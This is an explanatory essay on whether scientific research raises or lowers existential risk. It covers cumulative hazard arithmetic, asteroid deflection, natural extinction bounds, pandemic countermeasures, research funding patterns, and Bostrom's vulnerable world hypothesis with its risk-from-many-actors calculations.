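# Does Scientific Research Reduce Existential Risk?

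## What is being asked and the terms needed to answer it

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss of its prospects. Scientific research both lowers and raises that chance. Researchers have developed vaccines and learned to track asteroids that might hit the Earth. They have also built nuclear weapons, and advances in genetics may soon let people make viruses deadlier than any natural virus. Economists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether further research makes humanity safer on balance, partly because they are often answering different questions.

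The problem is most practical for someone who funds science. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) imagines a philanthropist who pays for work that makes scientific institutions more effective, such as randomised trials of how government agencies award their grants, or an organisation that systematically repeats important new experiments. The philanthropist's grants speed up science, and people become healthier and richer sooner. But the grants also bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons, and the resulting deaths could outweigh all the good the money did. Without the grants, the weapons would have come later, perhaps too late to do much harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing in company laboratories that the grants did not reach, and might by then have supplied a defence. Clancy treats the dilemma as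 a question of how large the benefits and harms are, and which arrive first.

### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive technology. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) gave the period of danger a name that is still used, "the time of perils". He pictured civilisations on many planets discovering the laws of nature and so gaining the power to save and to take lives on a new scale. Some set limits on what anyone may do and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity had entered a period of a few centuries in which the same technology lets it destroy itself or travel to other planets. In WIRED's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted attention from governments to individuals. He argued that nuclear bombs had stayed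 in the hands of states because they required rare materials and large facilities, whereas knowledge alone would be enough to use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wanted scientists to refuse work with the potential to cause harm. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that society would then have to tell millions of cancer patients that it was cancelling their future treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques.

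The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these fears into a field of study. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) catalogued the ways humanity could end and concluded that most of the danger now comes from human activity. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. A year later, in *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation at most a 50% chance of surviving to 2100. Both figures were personal judgements, and they measure different things because a civilisation can recover from collapse, while Bostrom counted only disasters from which there is no recovery.

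### Risk in one year and risk for all time

Bostrom classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. One person can recover from a stolen car but not from a fatal crash, and an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity as a whole cannot recover. His definition covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth, including a permanent halt to technology. On that definition, a world that gave up science for good would already have suffered an existential catastrophe, so science would reduce the risk partly by definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) counts only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This narrower definition is more useful because it leaves open whether science reduces the risk.

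The *hazard rate* is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Similarly, a light bulb's monthly hazard rate is the chance that a bulb still working today will fail within the next month.

*Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Yearly risks to humanity that look negligible can add up to a large one, just as a tiny chance of a fatal crash on each drive becomes a much larger chance over forty years of commuting. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 9.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other constant rates.

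| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically certain |

If the annual risk of catastrophe stays at today's level, or at any constant level above zero, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain given enough time. If the risk falls fast enough, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens can stay low. For example, if the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every fifty years, that chance is only about 7%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the probability of long-term survival as e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk. X is a sum of hazards and can exceed 1. At X = 2.3, the chance of survival is about 10%, and if X is infinite, survival is impossible. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to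 keep X finite.

Whether haste helps depends on the kind of danger people face. A *state risk* lasts as long as some condition lasts. A family sleeping in a house with a gas leak faces more danger with every extra night, and standing nuclear arsenals expose the world to danger in the same way. A *transition risk* comes from the act of moving to something new. In surgery, for example, the danger comes from the operation itself, and moving the date forward by a month need not change it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concludes that there is a standing reason to end a state risk soon, but no such general reason to hurry or delay a transition. One technology can involve both. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, but the first atomic test was seen as a transition risk, because some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion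 might ignite the atmosphere (physicists now know it could not have).

A *time of perils* is a limited period in which humanity can destroy itself and has not yet learned to prevent it. Clancy uses the phrase more narrowly, for the years after small groups become able to kill on a vast scale with engineered viruses. He leaves out dangers from AI, so his figures for the period are not estimates of all existential risk. The idea that the danger is temporary is a hypothesis, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. If it is false, and the hazard rate never falls, then by the arithmetic above humanity has no long future, however fast research goes.

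### Four questions that people run together

"Does science reduce existential risk?" can mean any of these:

- Did the science of the past lower the risk?
- Does one more average advance lower it?
- Does faster science lower it?
- Do particular, chosen kinds of research lower it?

The past looks splendid if the measure is health or income. It looks worse if the measure is existential risk, since by Bostrom's account there was probably no significant risk of this kind before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a very rare asteroid or comet impact. Even a good record would not settle what comes next. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from a research organisation, makes the point with a thought experiment in which every kind of progress moves ahead by one year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, say when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality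 of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final years. If some future invention triggers the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity has simply lost a year. Historians' evidence that progress has improved lives cannot distinguish the two cases, because all of it comes from before the end. (The essay is about the total value of the future. In the second case the catastrophe happens with or without the speed-up, so existential risk itself does not change, only the date.)

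The effect of one more advance depends on marginal research, the extra work that happens because of one more grant, scientist or reform. This work may differ from average research because the safest and most useful projects may already have funding, or because the new money may go to an unusually dangerous field. Clancy estimates the average value of science by comparing the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year, and he states his assumption that additional science has the same value. That assumption is a reasonable starting point, but a funder that mainly supports virology could not rely on it.

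Accelerating science means reaching every later level of technology sooner, with the order of discoveries unchanged. Its effect on risk can differ from that of a single advance. In some economic models of growth, a single advance can raise the hazard rate while acceleration lowers cumulative risk, because a faster civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. Conversely, one better vaccine may make the world safer, while accelerating all science brings forward both the vaccine and the weapon it was meant to stop. The weapon may arrive first if vaccines take longer to test and manufacture.

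Even if speeding up all research would reduce existential risk, speeding up only some of it might not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their basic result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard rate. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in overall speed. They also construct a case in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the acceleration can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Universities still produce most fundamental advances in the life sciences, while large companies drive progress in AI, so even if Clancy's philanthropist tried to improve all of science, the programme would mostly speed up one part of it. Almost any real grant will also speed up some research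 more than the rest.

Even if selected research reduces existential risk, science as a whole may not. Forethought points out that if advancing all of science would do harm but advancing some parts would do good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything.

### Science, technology and growth

People who argue about "progress" also differ over what they want to speed up. Science produces knowledge about how the world works. Technology is the ability to do something with that knowledge, and economic growth is an increase in what people produce and consume. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists quantum theory and the structure of DNA among the past century's scientific achievements, and the atomic bomb and penicillin among its technological ones. The three are only loosely linked. A poor country can grow for decades by installing machines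 that others invented, without any new science, and a published gene sequence may add to knowledge long before it adds to output.

The delay between a discovery and the growth it produces matters for risk. Clancy assumes that discoveries take a long time to become technologies and spread around the world, and that some growth would continue even if science paused, so in his model a one-year pause leads, much later, to one year of slower growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "technology" for nearly everything that changes the hazard rate, including the ability to impose a quarantine, and when they add government policy they treat the level of technology as the most that society could consume. Getting more technology and getting richer are therefore the same event in their model, but for a funder of biology they may be decades apart. Knowledge that helps an attacker could spread years before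 the same research has made anyone rich enough to pay for better defences, so a result about economic growth does not apply directly to a decision about research grants.

### Three meanings of "danger concentrated in a few actors"

Many writers on existential risk think a small number of people account for most of the danger, but they mean at least three different things by this.

**A few malicious people gain the means of mass destruction.** Joy feared this. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes science as steadily increasing what an ordinary person or small group can do, for good and ill. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway but did not threaten humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, in the 1980s and 1990s, tried and failed to get weapons that would kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier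 to develop today. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI systems skilled in hacking and virology to further lower the barriers to mass destruction. On this view, most scientists mean no harm, but their published results accumulate and can help someone who wants to kill.

**A few research projects carry most of the risk.** Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control pest mice, created a mousepox virus with 100% mortality, and 50% even among vaccinated mice. They soon published the work openly, although others suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The case shows that one well-meant project can matter far more than thousands of others, but a single example cannot show how much of the total risk such projects carry.

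**A few organisations control a decisive technology.** The danger in this case comes from governments or companies at the front of a field. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about this, and expect that a state bidding for dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. Nielsen worries even about an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly, and asks what would happen if the owner were Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. They find that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical factors.

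The remedies differ and can conflict. Reviewing experiments before they begin might have identified the danger of the mousepox experiment, but would do little to stop a government from racing its rivals. Restricting a technology to a few trusted laboratories keeps it from groups like Aum Shinrikyo, but also gives those laboratories, and whoever controls them, more power over everyone else.

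## How research lowers existential risk

Some research, such as work on vaccines and asteroid tracking, protects people directly. Science may also protect people indirectly by making them richer, since richer societies tend to spend more on safety. The value of direct protection depends on the size of the danger it removes, and the fossil record puts a very low upper limit on the size of natural dangers.

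### Moving an asteroid

In September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos to see whether the impact could change its path. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. Before the impact, Dimorphos completed an orbit every 11 hours and 55 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that the collision shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take a minute. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. Much of the push came from rock that the impact threw backwards, which drove the asteroid forwards as exhaust drives a rocket.

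The size of this extra push depends on what an asteroid is made of, so engineers cannot assume that another would respond the same way. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in late 2026 to examine the damage. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), the crater spans one whole face of the asteroid, which now tumbles as it orbits. Researchers still need its mass to calculate how much momentum it gained (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026).

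An asteroid the size of Dimorphos could destroy a city but not humanity. One 5 kilometres across, closer to the size that might cause extinction, would have about 36,000 times the mass at the same density, so DART was only a first step towards deflecting something that large. For the largest asteroids, surveys have probably done more to protect people than DART has. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and they know of none that will hit the Earth in the next century. Surveys can also give decades of warning, and a small change in an asteroid's speed that far ahead is enough to make it miss.

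### The most that ending natural risk could save

Asteroids are one of many natural dangers, some of which may still be unknown. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, accounted for unknown dangers by considering how long humans have already survived. Someone who rolls a die a hundred times without getting a six can be confident that it lands on six less than one time in six, even without knowing how it was weighted. Likewise, if natural extinction were likely in any given year, humans would probably not have lasted this long.

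Suppose the yearly risk of natural extinction, μ, has always been the same. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years. Setting e^(−μt) equal to 0.1 with t = 2,000,000 gives μ = 2.303 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 870,000 a year. At any higher rate, our ancestors would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting as long as they did. One-in-ten events are fairly common, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated the rate at which the chance of survival would have been one in a million, and repeated both calculations for our own species alone.

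| Record of survival | Years | Highest yearly risk if survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Highest yearly risk if survival had a 1 in a million chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

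If the chance of extinction from natural risks is 1 in 870,000 a year, ending all of them would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0115 percentage points a century. With the most cautious figure in the table, 1 in 14,000 a year, the reduction would be up to 0.7 points.

Survivorship bias could distort the limits, since a species that died out early leaves nobody to calculate them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that in a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so quickly. They would have a short history, whereas humans have a long one. In the simplest version of their model, the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. The answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long history, however dangerous its world. They find such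 a fixed timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The 1-in-870,000 figure is less reliable than the limits for *Homo sapiens* alone. It treats the survival of the genus *Homo* as the survival of our species, but several species in the genus, including *Homo erectus*, died out, and no other human species remains to carry on if ours dies out. One estimate of the extinction rate for mammals, about 1 in 560,000 a year, is also higher than this limit. All the limits in the table apply only to extinction. Early humans had no civilisation, so their survival is poor evidence about whether a supervolcano could permanently end ours.

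Modern life can also make natural dangers worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But for natural disease to carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction today, modern conditions would have to make it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, and people would then be responsible for most of the risk.

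Humanity has no long record of surviving the dangers it has only recently created. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. On the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but natural dangers would matter more only if it were far too high. The case for science as protection therefore rests mainly on dangers that people create. Planetary defence could add to those dangers. Sagan warned in *Pale Blue Dot* that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

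### Countermeasures

Vaccines, disease detection and clean air protect people from engineered diseases as well as natural ones. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Moderna designed a vaccine within days of seeing it, and volunteers received the first trial doses in March. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in December, eleven months after the genome was published. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the eleven months. Even so, Covid-19 had reached nearly every country before the first approval, and a much deadlier virus could do irreversible harm in that time.

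Early detection gives vaccine makers and hospitals more time to prepare. In 2013 Israeli health officials found poliovirus in sewage before it had paralysed anyone. They gave children across the country an extra vaccine, and no cases of paralysis followed. But the officials knew which virus they were looking for, and a test for known viruses could miss an engineered one. A system that sequenced all the genetic material in a sample would have a better chance of finding it.

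Disinfecting the air works even when nobody knows what the pathogen is. From the late 1950s, the physician Richard Riley and his colleagues in Baltimore piped air from a tuberculosis ward to cages of guinea pigs. Animals that breathed the untreated air caught tuberculosis, while those whose air had first passed ultraviolet lamps did not. Ultraviolet light damages genetic material, which every virus and bacterium needs, so an attacker would struggle to design a germ that could withstand strong lamps. But the lamps only help with airborne diseases, and only in buildings that already have them.

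Some countermeasures are ideas rather than equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, may make nuclear war less likely.

### Dangers nobody had seen

People cannot defend themselves against a danger they do not know about. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, scientists have become widely aware only in the last half-century that impacts from space have wiped out whole groups of species.

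Ozone loss shows how such a discovery can lead to action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone layer over its Halley station had thinned by about a third. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues later simulated a world in which production had kept growing, and two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Few people think this would have ended humanity, but without the chemistry nobody would have known why the ozone was disappearing or how to stop it. (Industrial chemists had also created the problem, by developing chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant.)

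The benefits of research on nuclear winter are less clear. In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze crops far from any explosion. The superpowers had been building hydrogen bombs for three decades without knowing this. Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be, and historians disagree about how much the finding influenced arms control. Governments had no substitute for nuclear weapons that was as easy to adopt as the substitutes chemical companies could sell for chlorofluorocarbons.

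Scientists can also warn of a danger before anyone creates it, as a group of biologists did in 2024 when they urged colleagues not to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

### Does research go where the danger is?

Clancy thinks scientists broadly turn to new dangers as they appear. If they do, nobody needs to plan these defences far ahead. His evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. In *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) compared NIH spending on 107 diseases in 2008 with the deaths and hospital stays each caused. They found a strong relationship, although no rule required one, and some evidence that money for clinical trials followed the harm more closely than other grants did. Clancy attributes the match to legislators responding to lobbyists, and to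 scientists and grant managers looking for important problems.

Even if funding matches harm in one year, it may not follow changes in harm. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) covers 46 diseases from 2008 to 2019 and measures harm as the number of healthy years people lose to illness or early death. In 2019, harm accounted for 29% of the variation in funding between diseases, while 2008 funding accounted for 88%. Changes in harm had almost no correlation with changes in funding (0.08). For example, spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled, while their share of the total harm rose by only 4%.

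Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found an even weaker match between funding and harm. They compared 26 diseases, leaving out HIV, which receives unusually high funding relative to the harm it causes in the United States. In 2019, none of their five measures of harm explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding. The studies disagree partly because Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases such as HIV, and Carter and Gevorkian did not. Studies from before 2008 also lacked the consistent spending categories that Sampat and colleagues used. Even allowing for these differences, the studies do not show that funding steadily follows harm.

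Research on a threat can grow faster in an emergency. Clancy points out that the NIH's institute for infectious diseases grew unusually fast in the 1980s, in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s, in anticipation of bioterrorism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers started more clinical trials than the possible death toll would have predicted, and about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned the disease. He expects an engineered pandemic that humanity survived to provoke a similar rush. Such a warning is plausible, since participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where skilled forecasters and subject experts debated catastrophic risks, thought a survivable engineered pandemic much more likely than one that causes extinction.

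A catastrophe that has never happened has no patients or bereaved families to campaign for research. In a study of 53 diseases over 19 years, the sociologist Rachel Best found that diseases with more advocacy received more money, partly at the expense of the others (Los Angeles Times, 2012). In the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, Best warned that not every disease can attract strong advocates. A hypothetical disease would presumably have even more difficulty attracting them.

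Governments sometimes pay to prevent disasters that have killed nobody. Germany gave about €130 million to the asteroid mission Hera, roughly 37% of its funding, which implies a total of about €350 million. Spending on bioterrorism is only a partial example, because much of it followed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. By the arithmetic above, asteroids are among the smaller threats to humanity's survival, but they are easy to picture, and astronomers can calculate exactly where they will go. A larger danger that is harder to imagine may get less money, at least until it has hurt someone.

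### Protective research and research in general

All these successes come from research that someone chose because it might protect people, or that happened to uncover a danger. They are a reason to fund more asteroid surveys and vaccines, and perhaps to favour defensive technologies, but they do not show that one more average research grant makes the world safer.

The usual reply is that protection often depends on basic science done for other reasons. One example is the Covid-19 vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961 while trying to understand how genes work. Manufacturers make it with an enzyme from T7, a bacterial virus that researchers had studied to learn how genes switch on. Injected mRNA can provoke a harmful immune reaction, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew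 Weissman showed that altering one of its chemical building blocks could largely prevent this. The fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells draw heavily on work on other drugs, including a treatment for a rare nerve disease.

Some of this was deliberate, because Weissman was hoping to make a vaccine against HIV. But a funder that supported only pandemic defence would probably have turned down the early work on T7. Research on nuclear winter has a similar history, since several of the scientists who predicted it had studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars.

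The reply is weaker than it looks, because tracing a vaccine back to its origins turns up only the basic research that helped. Someone could trace a weapon back to basic research in the same way. When molecular biologists learned to read and copy genes, they made mRNA vaccines possible and viruses easier to alter. In 1970, nobody deciding whether to fund research on T7 could have known which use would matter more.

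## How discoveries can put mass destruction within reach of a few people

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but Joy warned that a future weapon might need no rare materials. The danger a discovery adds therefore depends on how many people could use it as well as how much damage it could do.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

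Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it shut out would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating all glass and metal would have been hopeless. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

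Bostrom generalises from this example in his vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

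Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. He mentions a separate, stricter version for existential catastrophe.

### When one discovery is enough

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage.

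| Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Why they do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups | They want to destroy, and the means are easy to get |
| "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states | Attacking first pays, or waiting seems too dangerous |
| "Worse global warming" | Millions of ordinary people | Each gains a little from a slightly harmful act |
| "Surprising strangelets" | Responsible scientists or officials | They do not know about a hidden danger |

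Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a different form and so destroy the planet. Physicists think the chance of an experiment starting this process is negligible, but experts make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release energy equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute.

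A discovery can also create a vulnerability without giving anyone a new weapon. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither superpower expected to find and destroy all of the other's submarines. If researchers had made them easy to track, each side might have felt pressure to strike before it lost its own. Keeping dangerous technology away from terrorists would not have helped, since the danger came from the two governments that already had nuclear weapons.

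The danger from small groups depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. In this example, the two weapons are equally hard to make, but it would take hundreds of bombs to do as much damage as one release of the disease.

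The world stays permanently vulnerable unless people develop an affordable defence or the weapon somehow becomes impossible to make.

### Problems with the urn and with surveillance

Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude picture. If the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise, nobody could choose safer research. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their colours, and that strings connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others with it. He also suggests imagining a crowd of people reaching in, all hoping for money or citations.

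A deeper difficulty is that a technology's colour can depend on what people have already invented. A technique for altering viruses might be a black ball if making a vaccine takes a year, but a grey one if it takes a week. Bostrom's definition allows for this, since it concerns what happens by default in a particular kind of world, but the image of a ball with a fixed colour makes it easy to overlook.

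The hypothesis is also hard to test. A long run of harmless discoveries would be reassuring if all discoveries carried similar risks, but the steam engine is poor evidence about genetic engineering. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questions whether technology is moving the world towards something like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the answer.

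This governance could be extreme. Bostrom thinks the only general protection against easy nukes is for the police to catch attackers before they act. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might need to build it in advance, because a blogger could explain how to misuse a laboratory's result a week after it is published.

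Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never give way to a better one. Such a permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe under his definition.

False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million, or a thousand innocent people for every real threat. Surveillance of citizens would also do little to prevent a first strike, because their own government would order it.

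Bostrom also lists milder measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. Another is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine for it. These measures reduce the number of people who could misuse research without restricting most of it.

### The arithmetic of many people

Suppose N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each uses them in a given year with probability p. If they act independently and every attempt succeeds, the chance that none of them acts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk is therefore

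1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is small, this is very close to N × p. The table uses a p of 1 in 100 million. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of p, and no known weapon gives this power to so many people.

| People with the means (N) | Risk in one year | Risk within a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1% | 63% |
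| 10 million | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

A person with a 1-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year would seem harmless to anyone who knew them, but a million such people would make a catastrophe more likely than not within a century.

Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual gives a rough check on p. If one person in a million would use such a weapon at some point in a forty-year career, each person's average yearly chance of using it is 1 in 40 million, two and a half times the figure in the table. The true chance could be lower if trained scientists are less dangerous than people picked at random, or higher if the power attracts people who want to use it.

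An average also doesn't show whether a few people pose most of the danger. Suppose that, in a group of a million people, the average chance that a person will act in a given year is 1 in a million. If everyone is equally likely to act, the chance that at least one person does so that year is 63%. If one person is certain to act and nobody else ever would, the average is the same but the risk is 100%. Finding and stopping that person would eliminate the risk.

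Not knowing p has the opposite effect. Suppose p is the same for everyone and is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100 million. The average is still 1 in 100 million, but with a million capable people the risk over a century falls from 63% to about 43%, because in half of the cases there is no danger. Calculations that use a single best guess for p can therefore overstate the risk.

Many attempts would fail, so the yearly risk is roughly N × p × s, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Research can change each of these factors.

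Research raises N when it makes a difficult procedure cheap or turns it into a kit. People worried about this when a small team synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Training more biologists also raises N, whatever they go on to study. Research affects p less, because p depends mostly on people's motives. If p also includes accidents and well-meaning people's mistakes, safer laboratories would lower it. A successful attack might raise p by giving others the idea.

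More reliable techniques raise the chance of success, s, while vaccines and early detection lower it. With a million capable people and the table's value of p, a defence that stopped nine attempts in ten would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, as would reducing the number of capable people to 100,000. One project can also change both s and N. A better way of delivering genes into human cells might help doctors make vaccines, which would lower s, but also help more people learn to engineer viruses, which would raise N.

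In this formula, halving p roughly halves the yearly risk. Bostrom, however, thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the danger from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. He is uncertain how much harm one attacker could do, with possibilities ranging from a million deaths to the death of everyone alive, a span of nearly four powers of ten. If each power of ten is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers matters only in the band of cases where the full number could devastate civilisation but half could not. That band covers a factor of two, which is about 0.3 of a power of ten, or roughly 8% of the range.

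### Sotos's estimate

The physician John Sotos (2017) used the same arithmetic in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. He supposes that E people or governments can end civilisation and that each does so with yearly probability P. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons he sets E at 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if each leader's yearly chance of starting a war that ends civilisation were no higher than about 1 in 2,900.

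Biotechnology could make E far larger. To see how much larger, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, and roughly 180,000 of those names were on five or more papers. If a new technique gave just 10,000 people the means to cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of using it each year, the risk of catastrophe would reach 1% in about ten years. The median survival time would be about 700 years.

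In Sotos's most troubling case, hospitals around the world learn to treat cancer with viruses tailored to each patient, and employ a million people to design them. If each of those people could end civilisation, keeping the risk down to 1% over ten years would require that each had no more than a 1 in a billion chance of doing so in any year. Sotos thinks human nature may make that impossible.

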